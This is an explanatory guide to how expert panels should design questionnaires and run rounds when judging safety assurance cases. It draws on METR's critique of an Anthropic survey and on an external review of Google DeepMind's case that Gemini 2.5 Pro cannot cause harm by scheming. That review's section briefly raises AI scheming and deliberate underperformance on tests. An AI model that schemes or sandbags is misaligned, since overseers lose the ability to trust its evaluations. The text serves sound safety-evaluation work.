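Besides the rating scale, a questionnaire should offer at least three other answers: "the case gives no evidence on this", "I have not read the evidence" and "I am not competent to judge this". The facilitator has to ask the company for records in the first case, send the evaluator the relevant document in the second, and find another evaluator in the third. If evaluators instead give a middle score, such as 5, in all three cases, the facilitator will not know that any of these steps is needed.

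The opposite mistake, which Greenwell and colleagues call arguing from ignorance, is to treat a lack of evidence of a problem as evidence that there is none. Their example is the argument that developers have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. The same argument would be reasonable after a sufficiently thorough search, so the item should be "Who looked, where and for how long?"

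### A survey with most of the usual faults

Anthropic's argument about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The main question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher, known inside Anthropic as an L4, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). In its May 2026 review, METR described each of the survey's faults. The respondents were staff, but a panel of outside evaluators could easily repeat every mistake.

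The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and the opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could tell which answer their employer expected. METR did not object to mentioning the purpose, but thought the framing might make people understate what the model could do, which it rated a minor issue. The hospital would make the same mistake if it called its questionnaire "Confirming readiness for the March launch".

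The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as somebody who thought it was 45%. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but even if all 16 employees had ticked the lowest box straight away, each could have believed the model was nearly as likely as not to reach the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage. A facilitator can catch this kind of fault before sending out the questionnaire by filling it in with the most favourable answers it allows and checking whether they would establish the claim.

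Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify their answers, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, so it rated this a minor issue too.

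However, Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, which is a serious fault in running a questionnaire. If some of those five respondents misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 may have too, perhaps by imagining a harder one. Correcting only the five could hardly do anything but lower the panel's estimate of the risk. A facilitator who suspects a misreading should send the same clarification to everyone and let them all answer again.

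One of the five never directly answered the crucial question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One missing answer would matter more on S3's triage panel, which has only two or three competent judges, than it did among these 16 people.

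Anthropic's report also left out the word "modest" when it described the scaffolding improvements, so readers could have thought that employees had ruled out more than they had. The simplest way to prevent this is to print each questionnaire item word for word beside its results.

The survey also had problems that better wording would not have fixed. METR doubted that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their own work, especially when they haven't spent much time with the model. It wanted future surveys to describe what access each respondent had and for how long, which bears on their competence to judge the model. It also noted that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing the researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The inference from "cannot replace an entry-level researcher" to "very low risk" therefore needed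 a separate argument, and a panel questionnaire would need a separate item for it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but the survey did little to establish this. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

An improved version of the crucial question might read: "Suppose your colleagues spent three months on modest improvements to the tools and scaffolding around Opus 4.6. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it could then do the whole job of an entry-level researcher on your team? Give your lowest, highest and best estimates. Which tasks would be hardest for it? What result would change your best estimate by half? How many hours have you spent using the model on such tasks?" Respondents would also need a box for "I can't judge this", and the company would have to report how many people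 ticked it.

### How CERN's experts judged a list of doubts

The three senior CERN experts who reviewed the machine protection case had a different kind of form, because somebody had already filled it in. The team that built the case had sorted its 105 defeaters into six categories, according to how well public documents dealt with each doubt:

- Residual risk: nothing mitigates the risk.
- Not relevant: the doubt is no significant risk to the system.
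- Not explored: the documents do not discuss the scenario.
- Some understanding: the documents address the risk without spelling it out.
- Understood: the documents detail the doubt, but the mitigation is not simple or obvious.
- Well understood: the documents detail both the doubt and the mitigation.

Viger and colleagues presented the case to the experts, then gave them the list of defeaters (doubts about the case), sorted by category, and let them edit the case directly. They held a meeting afterwards to discuss the feedback, especially on the defeaters in the "not explored" category. The experts' comments changed the category of 27 defeaters and left 78 unchanged. The experts also made 20 comments in the case itself, which led the team to turn three claims into defeaters and add one new defeater.

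Giving experts draft answers to review uses their time efficiently, and these experts knew of measures and documents that the team had missed. But agreeing with an existing answer takes less effort than producing one. Whenever the experts changed a defeater's rating, they changed it to "understood" or "well understood". They may have known their machine better than the team did, but they were also judging their own organisation's system. A panel of outsiders given the same list might have rated some defeaters as less well understood than the team did.

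Viger and colleagues calculate that they identified 94% of the relevant defeaters, 102 out of 108. They had listed two of the six they missed but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant. The figure is probably too high, because the experts saw 105 doubts before anyone asked what was missing, and people who have just read a long list tend to think of similar things. The hospital can avoid this by collecting each evaluator's own objections before handing out the company's list.

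The six categories also combine several questions. When the experts explained how CERN deals with three of the "not explored" doubts, the team moved those doubts to "understood", although it had defined that category by what the documents contain. A panel would do better with three separate items for each defeater: whether the doubt is real, whether the system deals with it, and which page shows that it does. If an evaluator answers yes to the first two but can't find a page, the company knows it needs to document how the system deals with the doubt.

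### Trying it out on two people

The facilitator is unlikely to notice unclear questions, having written them. Two people from outside the panel can help find them by answering the questionnaire aloud. One might be a nurse from another hospital and the other someone who reviews safety arguments. Before answering each question, they explain in their own words what they think it means, and then they think aloud as they work on it. The facilitator takes notes and does not help.

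Suppose the nurse reads "unattended" as "nobody has spoken to the patient", while the safety reviewer reads it as "nobody has started treatment". Both could give T a high rating and mean different things. The hospital has to decide which meaning it intended and put that in the glossary. Other signs of trouble are a long pause, an answer to a different question, or a reason that doesn't match the rating.

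The facilitator should also time how long the items take to answer. If the nurse needs nine hours for all twelve and the hospital has paid for one day, the hospital has to cut items or find more money. Otherwise, tired evaluators will skip some.

Two testers will catch the worst items but miss some of the others. If a third of readers would misunderstand an item, the chance that at least one tester misunderstands it is about 56% with two testers and about 80% with four. A pilot with four colleagues might well have shown Anthropic that people had different thresholds in mind, before it had any answers to reinterpret. The hospital can start with two people, fix the items they misread, and test the new wording on two more.

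## Running the rounds: separate judgements, feedback and discussion

If the hospital's eight evaluators go through the tested questionnaire together, their verdict may reflect roughly one opinion instead of eight. Suppose the emergency doctor opens by saying that W looks fine to her. The statistician had a doubt about it but assumes that a doctor would know. The night nurse knows that her colleagues fill in the hourly log at the end of the shift, but nobody mentions logs. After forty minutes the panel agrees that W is acceptable, without having discussed the statistician's doubt or the late log entries.

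### Why people answer before they talk

People tend to go along with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. The participants repeated that answer about a third of the time. It is much harder to judge whether test cases "resemble" real patients than to compare the lengths of lines, so an evaluator who is alone in doubting S2 has even less clear evidence to rely on when she disagrees with the group.

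Rank and confidence add to the pressure. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* lists deference to high-status or vocal members among the drawbacks of letting reviewers interact. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of research on expert judgements of safety risk, Rae and Alexander (2017) add that groups may settle on the most confident opinion. This works well when most people know the right answer, but when most are wrong, the least confident person is more likely to be right. Nobody can tell in advance which situation the group is in.

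Groups also spend their time on what everybody already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to choose between candidates in a student election. When every member had read everything, most groups picked the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, so that each read about only some of them, most groups picked somebody else. The nurse's knowledge of the log is also information that only some members have.

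Separate written answers show the facilitator what each evaluator thought before anyone else could influence their judgement. They also keep the evaluators' errors from becoming more alike.

Discussion can do a lot of damage, but Rae and Alexander cautiously suggest that it is worth the risk, because it can expose mistakes in reasoning and give people facts they lacked. How well it works depends on the question. When the answer is obvious once somebody says it, as with a riddle, one person who has it can win over the rest. On other questions, such as a celebrity's age, somebody with the wrong answer can be as persuasive as somebody with the right one. Where no answer is demonstrably correct, groups tend to move towards the majority view.

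A questionnaire about an assurance case contains both kinds of question. If one evaluator points out that a man could have a heart attack 55 minutes before the nurse reaches him, everyone can see that W is invalid. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that 70 of the last 100 patients have a "similar" test case. Discussion should therefore help more with argument steps than with matters of degree.

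Probability problems are an exception because their correct answers can sound wrong. Rae and Alexander give the example of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it has no prize. Switching doors doubles the contestant's chance of winning, but incorrect solutions often persuade people more easily than the correct one. If an item depends on a calculation, someone should write it out before the panel discusses the item.

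### Four ways to organise a group

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, and participants revise their own. This repeats until the answers settle or the budget runs out. In the classic version the participants never meet, so senior members can't put pressure on junior ones in person, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

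Many Delphi studies feed back little more than averages, but feedback on an assurance case has to consist mainly of reasons. An evaluator can learn from the panel's median estimate of missed emergencies, say 4%, because the others may know more than she does. But if she is told that the median rating of W is 7, she learns only that she is in the minority. Delphi suits panels that can't meet or whose members are afraid of each other, but it is slow at clearing up misunderstandings, because it takes a week to settle by post what would take ten seconds in person. Some researchers now run it with language models in place of people.

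On a small panel, anonymity is also weaker than it looks. If an evaluator writes that nurses fill in the log at the end of the shift, everyone will guess who wrote it. The facilitator can hide who gave each rating but often can't hide who gave each reason, and should tell the evaluators this.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe the steps roughly like this:

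1. Each person investigates the questions, asks what they mean and gives a private answer, including how uncertain she is.
2. The facilitator shows the group how the answers compare, and the members discuss their interpretations, reasons and evidence.
3. Each person gives a second and final estimate, again in private.
4. The facilitator aggregates the final estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

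Unlike the participants in many Delphi studies, the members talk to each other, revise only once and don't have to reach a consensus.

The IDEA protocol was designed for numerical estimates, but people have adapted it for other uses. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed issues that might become important, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. They tried to agree on what the terms meant but not on the scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes something similar for journal manuscripts, which are more like assurance cases. Reviewers would write out their reasons before sharing them, then question each other's. The editor would see which reasons held up, and the journal could reveal the reviewers' names at the end to discourage lazy anonymous reviewing. The proposal comes from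 people who helped develop IDEA, and they say its effect on peer review is still untested.

IDEA suits a panel that wants to keep its disagreements visible, but its last step, averaging the ratings, is its weakest for judging arguments. If half the panel has found a counterexample to W and the other half hasn't, the average rating doesn't match anyone's opinion.

The Sheffield method, which statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed, also starts with private judgements and a discussion. The group then has to agree on one answer, which is what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion. Members don't have to agree on what they themselves believe, which might be impossible. The statistician can still think the test report is worthless and accept that such an observer would give it some weight.

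For an argument, the hospital might ask whether a sensible board member who had heard everything would accept the step from S1, S2 and S3 to T. This method suits a commissioning body that needs one agreed text, and it is good for settling what a claim means. It is risky for finding flaws, because the panellists are again under pressure to agree and the loudest may end up deciding what the board member would think. It needs a facilitator who will say so when the panel doesn't agree.

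SSHAC is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote guidelines in 1997 for estimating earthquake risk at American nuclear sites. Two large studies in the 1980s had produced very different estimates for the same places. The committee concluded that many of the problems came from how such studies were run, so it recommended giving experts separate roles. Resource experts supply data without taking a side. Proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators question both groups, set aside any theory of their own and judge the whole range of defensible views. In the more demanding versions, a peer-review panel follows the work as it happens and can object if the evaluators ignore a school of thought.

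These roles fit an assurance case well. The company is a proponent because it wrote the argument. The rota manager and the doctor who designed the company's test are resource experts. But nobody has the job of arguing that the assistant is unsafe, so the hospital has to appoint someone. The full process can take years, which is far too much for one triage program. It makes more sense for a reactor or an AI developer's most dangerous systems, where the people who know most also have the largest stake in the answer.

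The hospital should probably use IDEA for its rounds and SSHAC's roles for its witnesses. It could keep the Sheffield question for the wording of the final report, and use Delphi if the panel can't meet.

### Does a second round make people more accurate?

The best numbers on this come from Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues' study for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many of a new type of aircraft it might lose. Twenty people answered a spreadsheet of questions in their own time over two and a half weeks. They then attended one of two workshops, each lasting two days, and answered again. The spreadsheet included links to the sources of the answers to its seed questions, and some participants took these for background reading. Eleven of the twenty had read or already knew at least one source, so the researchers could score only the other nine, on 14 seed questions.

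Each of the nine experts had given ranges that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Before the discussion, a typical expert's ranges contained it for 5 of the 14 questions (36%). After the discussion, eight of the nine did better, typically by two or three questions. This is a large gain, but a typical expert's ranges still contained the true value for only about half of the questions. Seven of the nine also moved their best estimates closer to the truth.

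The discussion hardly changed the simple average of the nine experts' judgements. The average's ranges contained the true value for 13 of the 14 questions both before and after the discussion. Its best estimates became slightly more accurate and its ranges slightly wider. Averages that weighted experts by tested accuracy did a little worse on the study's main score after the discussion. A commissioning body that only wants an average could save the cost of the workshop.

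Even the individual gains may not all be due to discussion. There was no comparison group that answered twice without talking, and Rae and Alexander cite evidence that people can improve just by making the same judgement again later. The researchers also changed some seed questions between the rounds, from ratios to plain counts, because the ratios had confused people, so some of the improvement may have come from people understanding the questions better.

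The discussion also had benefits that the scores don't measure. It showed that one question had two equally reasonable readings, so the researchers split it. A second facilitator's notes yielded more than 200 factors that could raise or lower the losses. In their earlier reef study, Hemming and colleagues also noted that the dialogue can reveal rival causal explanations that need investigating. Findings like these are the main product of a panel judging an argument, because the company can do more with one newly discovered way for a patient to be forgotten than with a slightly more accurate average.

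### Twelve safety experts and one failure rate

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, ran an experiment that comes closer to the work of a safety panel. They asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge how likely a safety function was to fail when needed. All of them knew such systems, and some had spent many years developing and assessing them. The experts gave judgements in four phases:

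1. They heard a 20-minute presentation about the system and how its designers had implemented the function.
2. Each expert could ask for more information and received it individually, if it existed.
3. Everyone saw all the information that anyone had received.
4. They discussed their decisions with each other, in what the researchers called a Delphi phase.

Three of the twelve were doubters, who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others, as a group, were about 90% confident that the function met SIL 2 or better, meaning that it would fail no more than once in 100 demands. Yet the failure rate that resulted from their judgements was 0.01, right at the limit of SIL 2. A small chance that the system is very bad can raise the average this much. For example, if someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.07, their average is (0.9 × 0.003)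 + (0.1 × 0.07), or about 0.01.

Bloomfield and colleagues mainly wanted to know the shape of experts' uncertainty, so they do not analyse how far each phase moved the answers. The experiment is therefore not evidence that discussion makes safety experts more accurate. It does show that experts given the same opportunity to learn about a system can still disagree widely, and that a panel can contain a sceptical minority which a single average would hide.

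The design is worth copying. In an ordinary two-round review, the ratings don't show whether an evaluator changed her rating because she read a new document or because she gave in to a colleague. A facilitator can tell the two apart by asking for judgements after sharing the information and again after the discussion. The third phase also deals with unshared information before anybody has to defend a position. If the night nurse asks for the Sunday rota, the statistician sees it too and learns that somebody thought it worth asking for.

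### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives an unusually detailed account of a team reviewing a real safety argument. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that this model had neither.

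The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the authors' wish to show that it was. A panel can adopt the same attitude while collecting objections, but should drop it before rating the items.

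When the team combined the doubts that each reviewer had listed alone on first reading, the list already contained many of the concerns the team later developed. This step probably produced more for the effort than anything else the team did. Reviewers with more experience of AI, its evaluation or safety assurance spotted more of the problems immediately. Experience did not predict numerical accuracy in the reef study, so finding flaws may be a different skill from estimating numbers, though six people is a small sample.

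At the end, the team compared the first lists with its finished work and found several significant points that nobody had developed in six weeks of structured review. One was that the case treated a capability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part. Another was that the case covered what the model could do but not what it tended to do. A facilitator should make this comparison halfway through, while there is still time to follow up.

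**Parallel work and mutual critique.** The team then split into work streams that suited people's backgrounds. Two reviewers checked the logic of every element, taking separate branches, and then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, but had not explained how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. One defeater the reviewers added was that the headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covered only harm through scheming.

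The team had to draw its own model of the deployed system, which had eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human overseers. This led to the useful discovery that DeepMind's tests examined only one of them, the language model.

**Looking for counterexamples.** DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was below the $1 billion they had set as the threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike example is strong, and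 one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The reviewers needed no special method to find it.

Two reviewers compared how likely each test result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They graded the support in words: moderate for the claim that the model did badly on these tests, and weak for the claim that it lacked the capabilities that would matter in use.

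The team found the exercise valuable for making people look at the evidence from several angles, but said its outputs were "not directly useful" and recommends it only if time permits. That seems slightly harsh, because the same close reading showed that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on a single task, so DeepMind had far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it appeared to have. A panel could look for this kind of overlap without assigning grades.

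A counter-case is a structured argument that the original case fails to justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will happen. The team brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. In one, they argued that the tests could not show that the capabilities were absent, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. In another, they argued that DeepMind had neither specified human oversight in enough detail nor provided evidence that it was strong enough. In the last, they argued that tests of a finished product can't replace assurance about the organisation and process that produced it.

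Barrett and colleagues recommend counter-cases for finding new doubts and for turning existing ones into a stronger argument. The last of the three, for example, raised doubts about safety culture and control over later changes to the model. No box in DeepMind's diagram covered either issue, so a reviewer going from box to box could easily have missed them.

The team did not try to state its overall confidence in the top claim, because it thought this is most useful once a case is logically sound and its authors have dealt with the defeaters. The hospital could likewise save time by postponing that item until the company has repaired W.

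All this is the reviewers' own opinion of their work. No second team reviewed the case by a simpler method, so nobody knows how much six careful readers would have found without the structure. Because so many concerns surfaced in the first readings, a panel with little money should fund those readings first, then mutual critique and one or two counter-cases.

### A timetable for nine people

The hospital's panel of eight evaluators and a facilitator could work to this schedule:

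| Week | What happens | Days per evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluators practise on an old case. Each then reads the triage case alone, lists her doubts and answers the open item about what is missing. | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Each evaluator answers the remaining items alone, with reasons and page numbers, and sends the facilitator her questions for the company. | 2 |
| 4 | Everyone receives all the company's answers and revises any rating they affect. Two pairs each write a one-page counter-case. | 1 |
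| 5 | The facilitator circulates all ratings and reasons, without names, two days before a two-day meeting. | 2 |
| 6 | Each evaluator answers the items again, alone, and explains every change. | 0.5 |
| 7 | The evaluators check that the draft report gives their reasons correctly. | 0.5 |

That comes to 64 paid days for the evaluators, or about three person-months. To give the company a month for repairs before a March launch, the panel should start at the beginning of December, which allows two weeks for the holidays.

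Evaluators give their second set of answers after the meeting, so that they can reread a document and answer without the emergency doctor sitting opposite them. A gap of a few days is enough. If they wait a month, they will have forgotten the discussion.

The facilitator's work before the meeting is mostly clerical. She chases missing answers, sends every reply from the company to everyone, and removes names from the ratings. She also checks that the questionnaire covers every doubt from the first week. She puts the items that evaluators disagree on most, and that most affect the verdict, at the start of the first day, when people are still alert.

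In the meeting, the facilitator starts each item by showing the full spread of ratings and asking for the best reasons at both ends. She invites the most junior person to speak first and the most senior last. She also asks each evaluator in turn what they know about the matter that isn't in the case, which is how the log finally comes up. If two people are reading an item differently, she stops the debate and rewrites or splits the item. Evaluators who have recused themselves stay silent on the items concerned, as the Australian researchers asked participants who had seen the answers to do. The facilitator needs a note-taker because she can't lead the discussion and record it at the same time.

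The facilitator should keep her own opinion of the case to herself and avoid phrases like "we seem to be agreed". Hemming and colleagues had the impression that people discussed things more fully face to face than remotely, but that strong personalities were harder to manage in person. If somebody keeps dominating the discussion, the facilitator can have everyone write for five minutes before anyone speaks.

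### Signs that a discussion has gone wrong

The clearest warning is that the ratings converge while the reasons stay the same. Suppose the eight evaluators first rate W at 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the three lowest all write that nothing in the case sends anyone to a patient the assistant has flagged. After the meeting, the ratings are 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The average has risen from 5.5 to about 6.8 and the panel looks much more united. But if those three evaluators have written the same reason again, or "happy to go with the group", the gap they found in the case is still there. The same change in the ratings would have been good news if the company had produced a rule in week 4 that a nurse goes to every flagged patient at once.

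The facilitator can check for this by asking everyone who changed a rating to name the fact or argument that changed it. An answer such as "She was very convincing" may be honest, but it gives no reason to think better of W. If nobody can name a fact or argument, the report should give both sets of ratings and say that nobody gave a new reason for the second set.

Other bad signs are easy to spot in the notes. The ratings may all have moved towards one person's, particularly if that person is the most senior. People may have changed their ratings on items they had said they were not competent to judge. An objection from the first round may have disappeared without anyone answering it, or the panel may have spent two days on documents everyone had already read. It is also a bad sign if nobody changed anything, since eight people who have just heard each other's evidence would normally learn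 something.

If only one or two items look like this, the facilitator can circulate the unanswered objection in writing and ask for replies to it alone. If most of them do, another meeting of the same people will probably have the same result. The hospital should then treat the first-round answers as the panel's judgement, and ask someone who was not at the meeting to read the reasons and say which objections still need an answer.

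## Errors of individual judgement and how to test for them

Answering separately keeps the evaluators from influencing each other, but each of them can still make mistakes. The emergency doctor could spend two days alone with the case and still misjudge it in ways that psychologists have studied for fifty years. The facilitator can design the questionnaire to reduce some of these errors. For others, she can only test the evaluators to find out how large the problem is.

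### How the errors appear in a safety argument

Overconfidence is the most frequently measured error. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports on 33 applications of one elicitation method between 2006 and March 2015. Experts failed the test of statistical accuracy only if a perfectly calibrated person would do as badly less than 5% of the time, and 227 of the 320 experts failed. On the triage panel, an overconfident doctor might write that the assistant will miss "2 to 4%" of emergencies, although she has never seen anyone use it on a real patient.

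Anchoring means starting from a number somebody else has supplied and adjusting it too little. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Arizona to value a house, and varied only the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000, so the valuations differed by about half as much as the asking prices. In an assurance case, the anchor is the developer's figure. If the company reports that the assistant misses 3% of emergencies, an evaluator who would otherwise have guessed 15% may write 6%. Strigini suspects that expert opinions in a case also become anchors, which people revise too slowly when experience contradicts them. The facilitator can ask for the evaluators' own estimates before they see the company's, which takes almost no extra effort.

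Reviewers are prone to confirmation bias too. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. Reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 out of 6 when the results fitted the view they probably held, and 2.4 when the results contradicted it. The manuscript also contained a small accidental inconsistency, which about seven in ten of the reviewers who disliked the results noticed, compared with only about a quarter of those who liked them. A nurse who hopes the assistant will make her nights easier may likewise read the test report less carefully than she thinks, particularly if the report is well written.

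Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. An evaluator who lost a patient to sepsis last winter will ask about sepsis and may forget strokes. People also neglect whatever is missing from the page. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. People gave about 8% to "all other problems". When other people saw the diagram without three of its branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

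That diagram was a fault tree, a standard tool in safety engineering, so the experiment is also a reason to be wary of mistaking a clear diagram for a strong argument, since a tidy tree looks complete. Strigini adds that a notation that seems easy to grasp can give people a false idea of its formal meaning. Rushby thinks diagrams may help people find their way around a case, but doubts that they help much in assessing it. Both views are the opinions of experienced people, not measurements. A sensible precaution is to have evaluators judge W from its written justification before they look at the diagram.

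Experts also answer questions outside their field, often without noticing. In a 1988 study by Roger Cooke and two colleagues, experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their own field, but about the same on questions from outside it. When the emergency doctor judges the test statistics, her twenty years in medicine may make her sound confident without improving her judgement. The competence question in each item is meant to detect this, but it works only if she answers it honestly.

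None of these experiments used an assurance case, so they indicate the direction of each error on a panel better than its size. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, but that finding concerns the people who write cases rather than the panellists who read them.

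### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe, and this purpose worries her. In a slide presentation, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find an argument, and some evidence, that a system is safe, whether it is or not. She adds that confirmation bias leads people who set out to prove a system safe to focus on evidence that it is. She concludes that nobody should certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

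The objection applies to a panel as well as to the author. Evaluators mostly read evidence that the author selected, in the order the author chose, and they use the questionnaire to go through it claim by claim. The same selection can therefore mislead all eight members of a panel, even if they judge independently.

Leveson's remedy is to look for ways the system could be unsafe. The blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) reproduces her advice that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that there are none, so the goal should be "exploration" and not "confirmation". Her best example is an assessment of a new missile defence system by people with no stake in it. Using STPA, a hazard analysis method she developed, they looked for ways the system might launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every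 component worked as its designers intended. This is strong evidence that a deliberate search for hazards can find them, but weaker evidence against safety cases, because nobody checked whether a competent panel reviewing one would have found the same scenarios, and Leveson is reporting on her own method.

Defenders of safety cases mostly concede the bias but disagree about what follows from it. Peter Wilkinson helped develop the safety case regime for British offshore oil in the 1990s, so he has a stake in the question too. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that this bias is why the British and Australian regimes rely on a regulator who challenges each case rigorously. It adds that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since a rulebook amounts to a claim that anyone who follows it will be safe. An engineer in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* goes further, arguing that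 any regime in which developers supply the evidence is vulnerable because they can present even true facts selectively.

Wilkinson also objects to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He found no source for it and says that published North Sea data do not support it. He does not claim the opposite, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes.

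Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts most of Leveson's criticisms of safety cases but attributes the problems to how people use them. In his method, authors check each layer of the argument for two kinds of challenge before they write the next. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the author called impossible. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the argument supports the claim, which may still be true. Independent reviewers then examine the result, possibly several times during development. This is better than looking for doubts at the end, but the people who wrote the argument are still the first to check it.

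Rushby's reply is the most useful for a panel. He thinks the most telling defeaters ask how the system is supposed to achieve safety, and nobody can ask that properly until someone has written down a detailed answer. Nobody can know whether a list of defeaters is complete either, whereas the parts of a positive argument have to fit together, which makes some gaps visible. He adds that motivated outsiders are known to be good at criticising other people's arguments.

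Writing a case can change the author's mind. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes preparing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, so he expected to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that the device increased the risk. This is one man's recollection, but such an outcome would seem unlikely given Leveson's argument.

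Leveson is right about the author's goal, and evaluators should not start from it, which is another reason for the panel to do its own hazard analysis first. But her remedy gives the hospital no basis for deciding when to approve the assistant. If a search finds no danger, the assistant may be safe or the search may have been poor, and the hospital needs an argument to tell which. Rejecting everything isn't safe either. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive conservatism can lead people to reject good systems, and if the nurses already miss emergencies that the assistant would catch, some patients will be worse off without it.

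### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's "classical model" uses a test to deal with unreliable experts (Cooke, 2013, *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*). Experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst then calculates two scores for each expert and gives more weight to those who did well.

The calibration score measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. If she gives 90% ranges, about 5% of true values should fall below her range, 90% inside it and 5% above it. Call the shares that actually fall in those places *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The gap between what she promised and what happened is

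*D* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.90) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.05),

where ln is the natural logarithm and any term with a share of zero counts as zero. With *n* questions, the calibration score is exp(−*nD*). It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 is a reason to doubt her ranges.

The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by saying "between 0 and 100%". It compares her answer with that of somebody who considers every value on the scale equally likely. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the shares of the scale that lie below, inside and above her range. Her information score for that question is

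0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.90 ln(0.90/*r*₂) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₃),

and the analyst averages it over the questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores.

Suppose the hospital asks three evaluators ten seed questions whose answers are percentages, such as "Of the patients who came in with chest pain last January, what percentage were having a heart attack?" To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each gives the same range for every question.

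| | Statistician | Emergency doctor | Night nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 30 to 70 | 45 to 55 | 10 to 90 |
| True values inside the range | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| True values above the range | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
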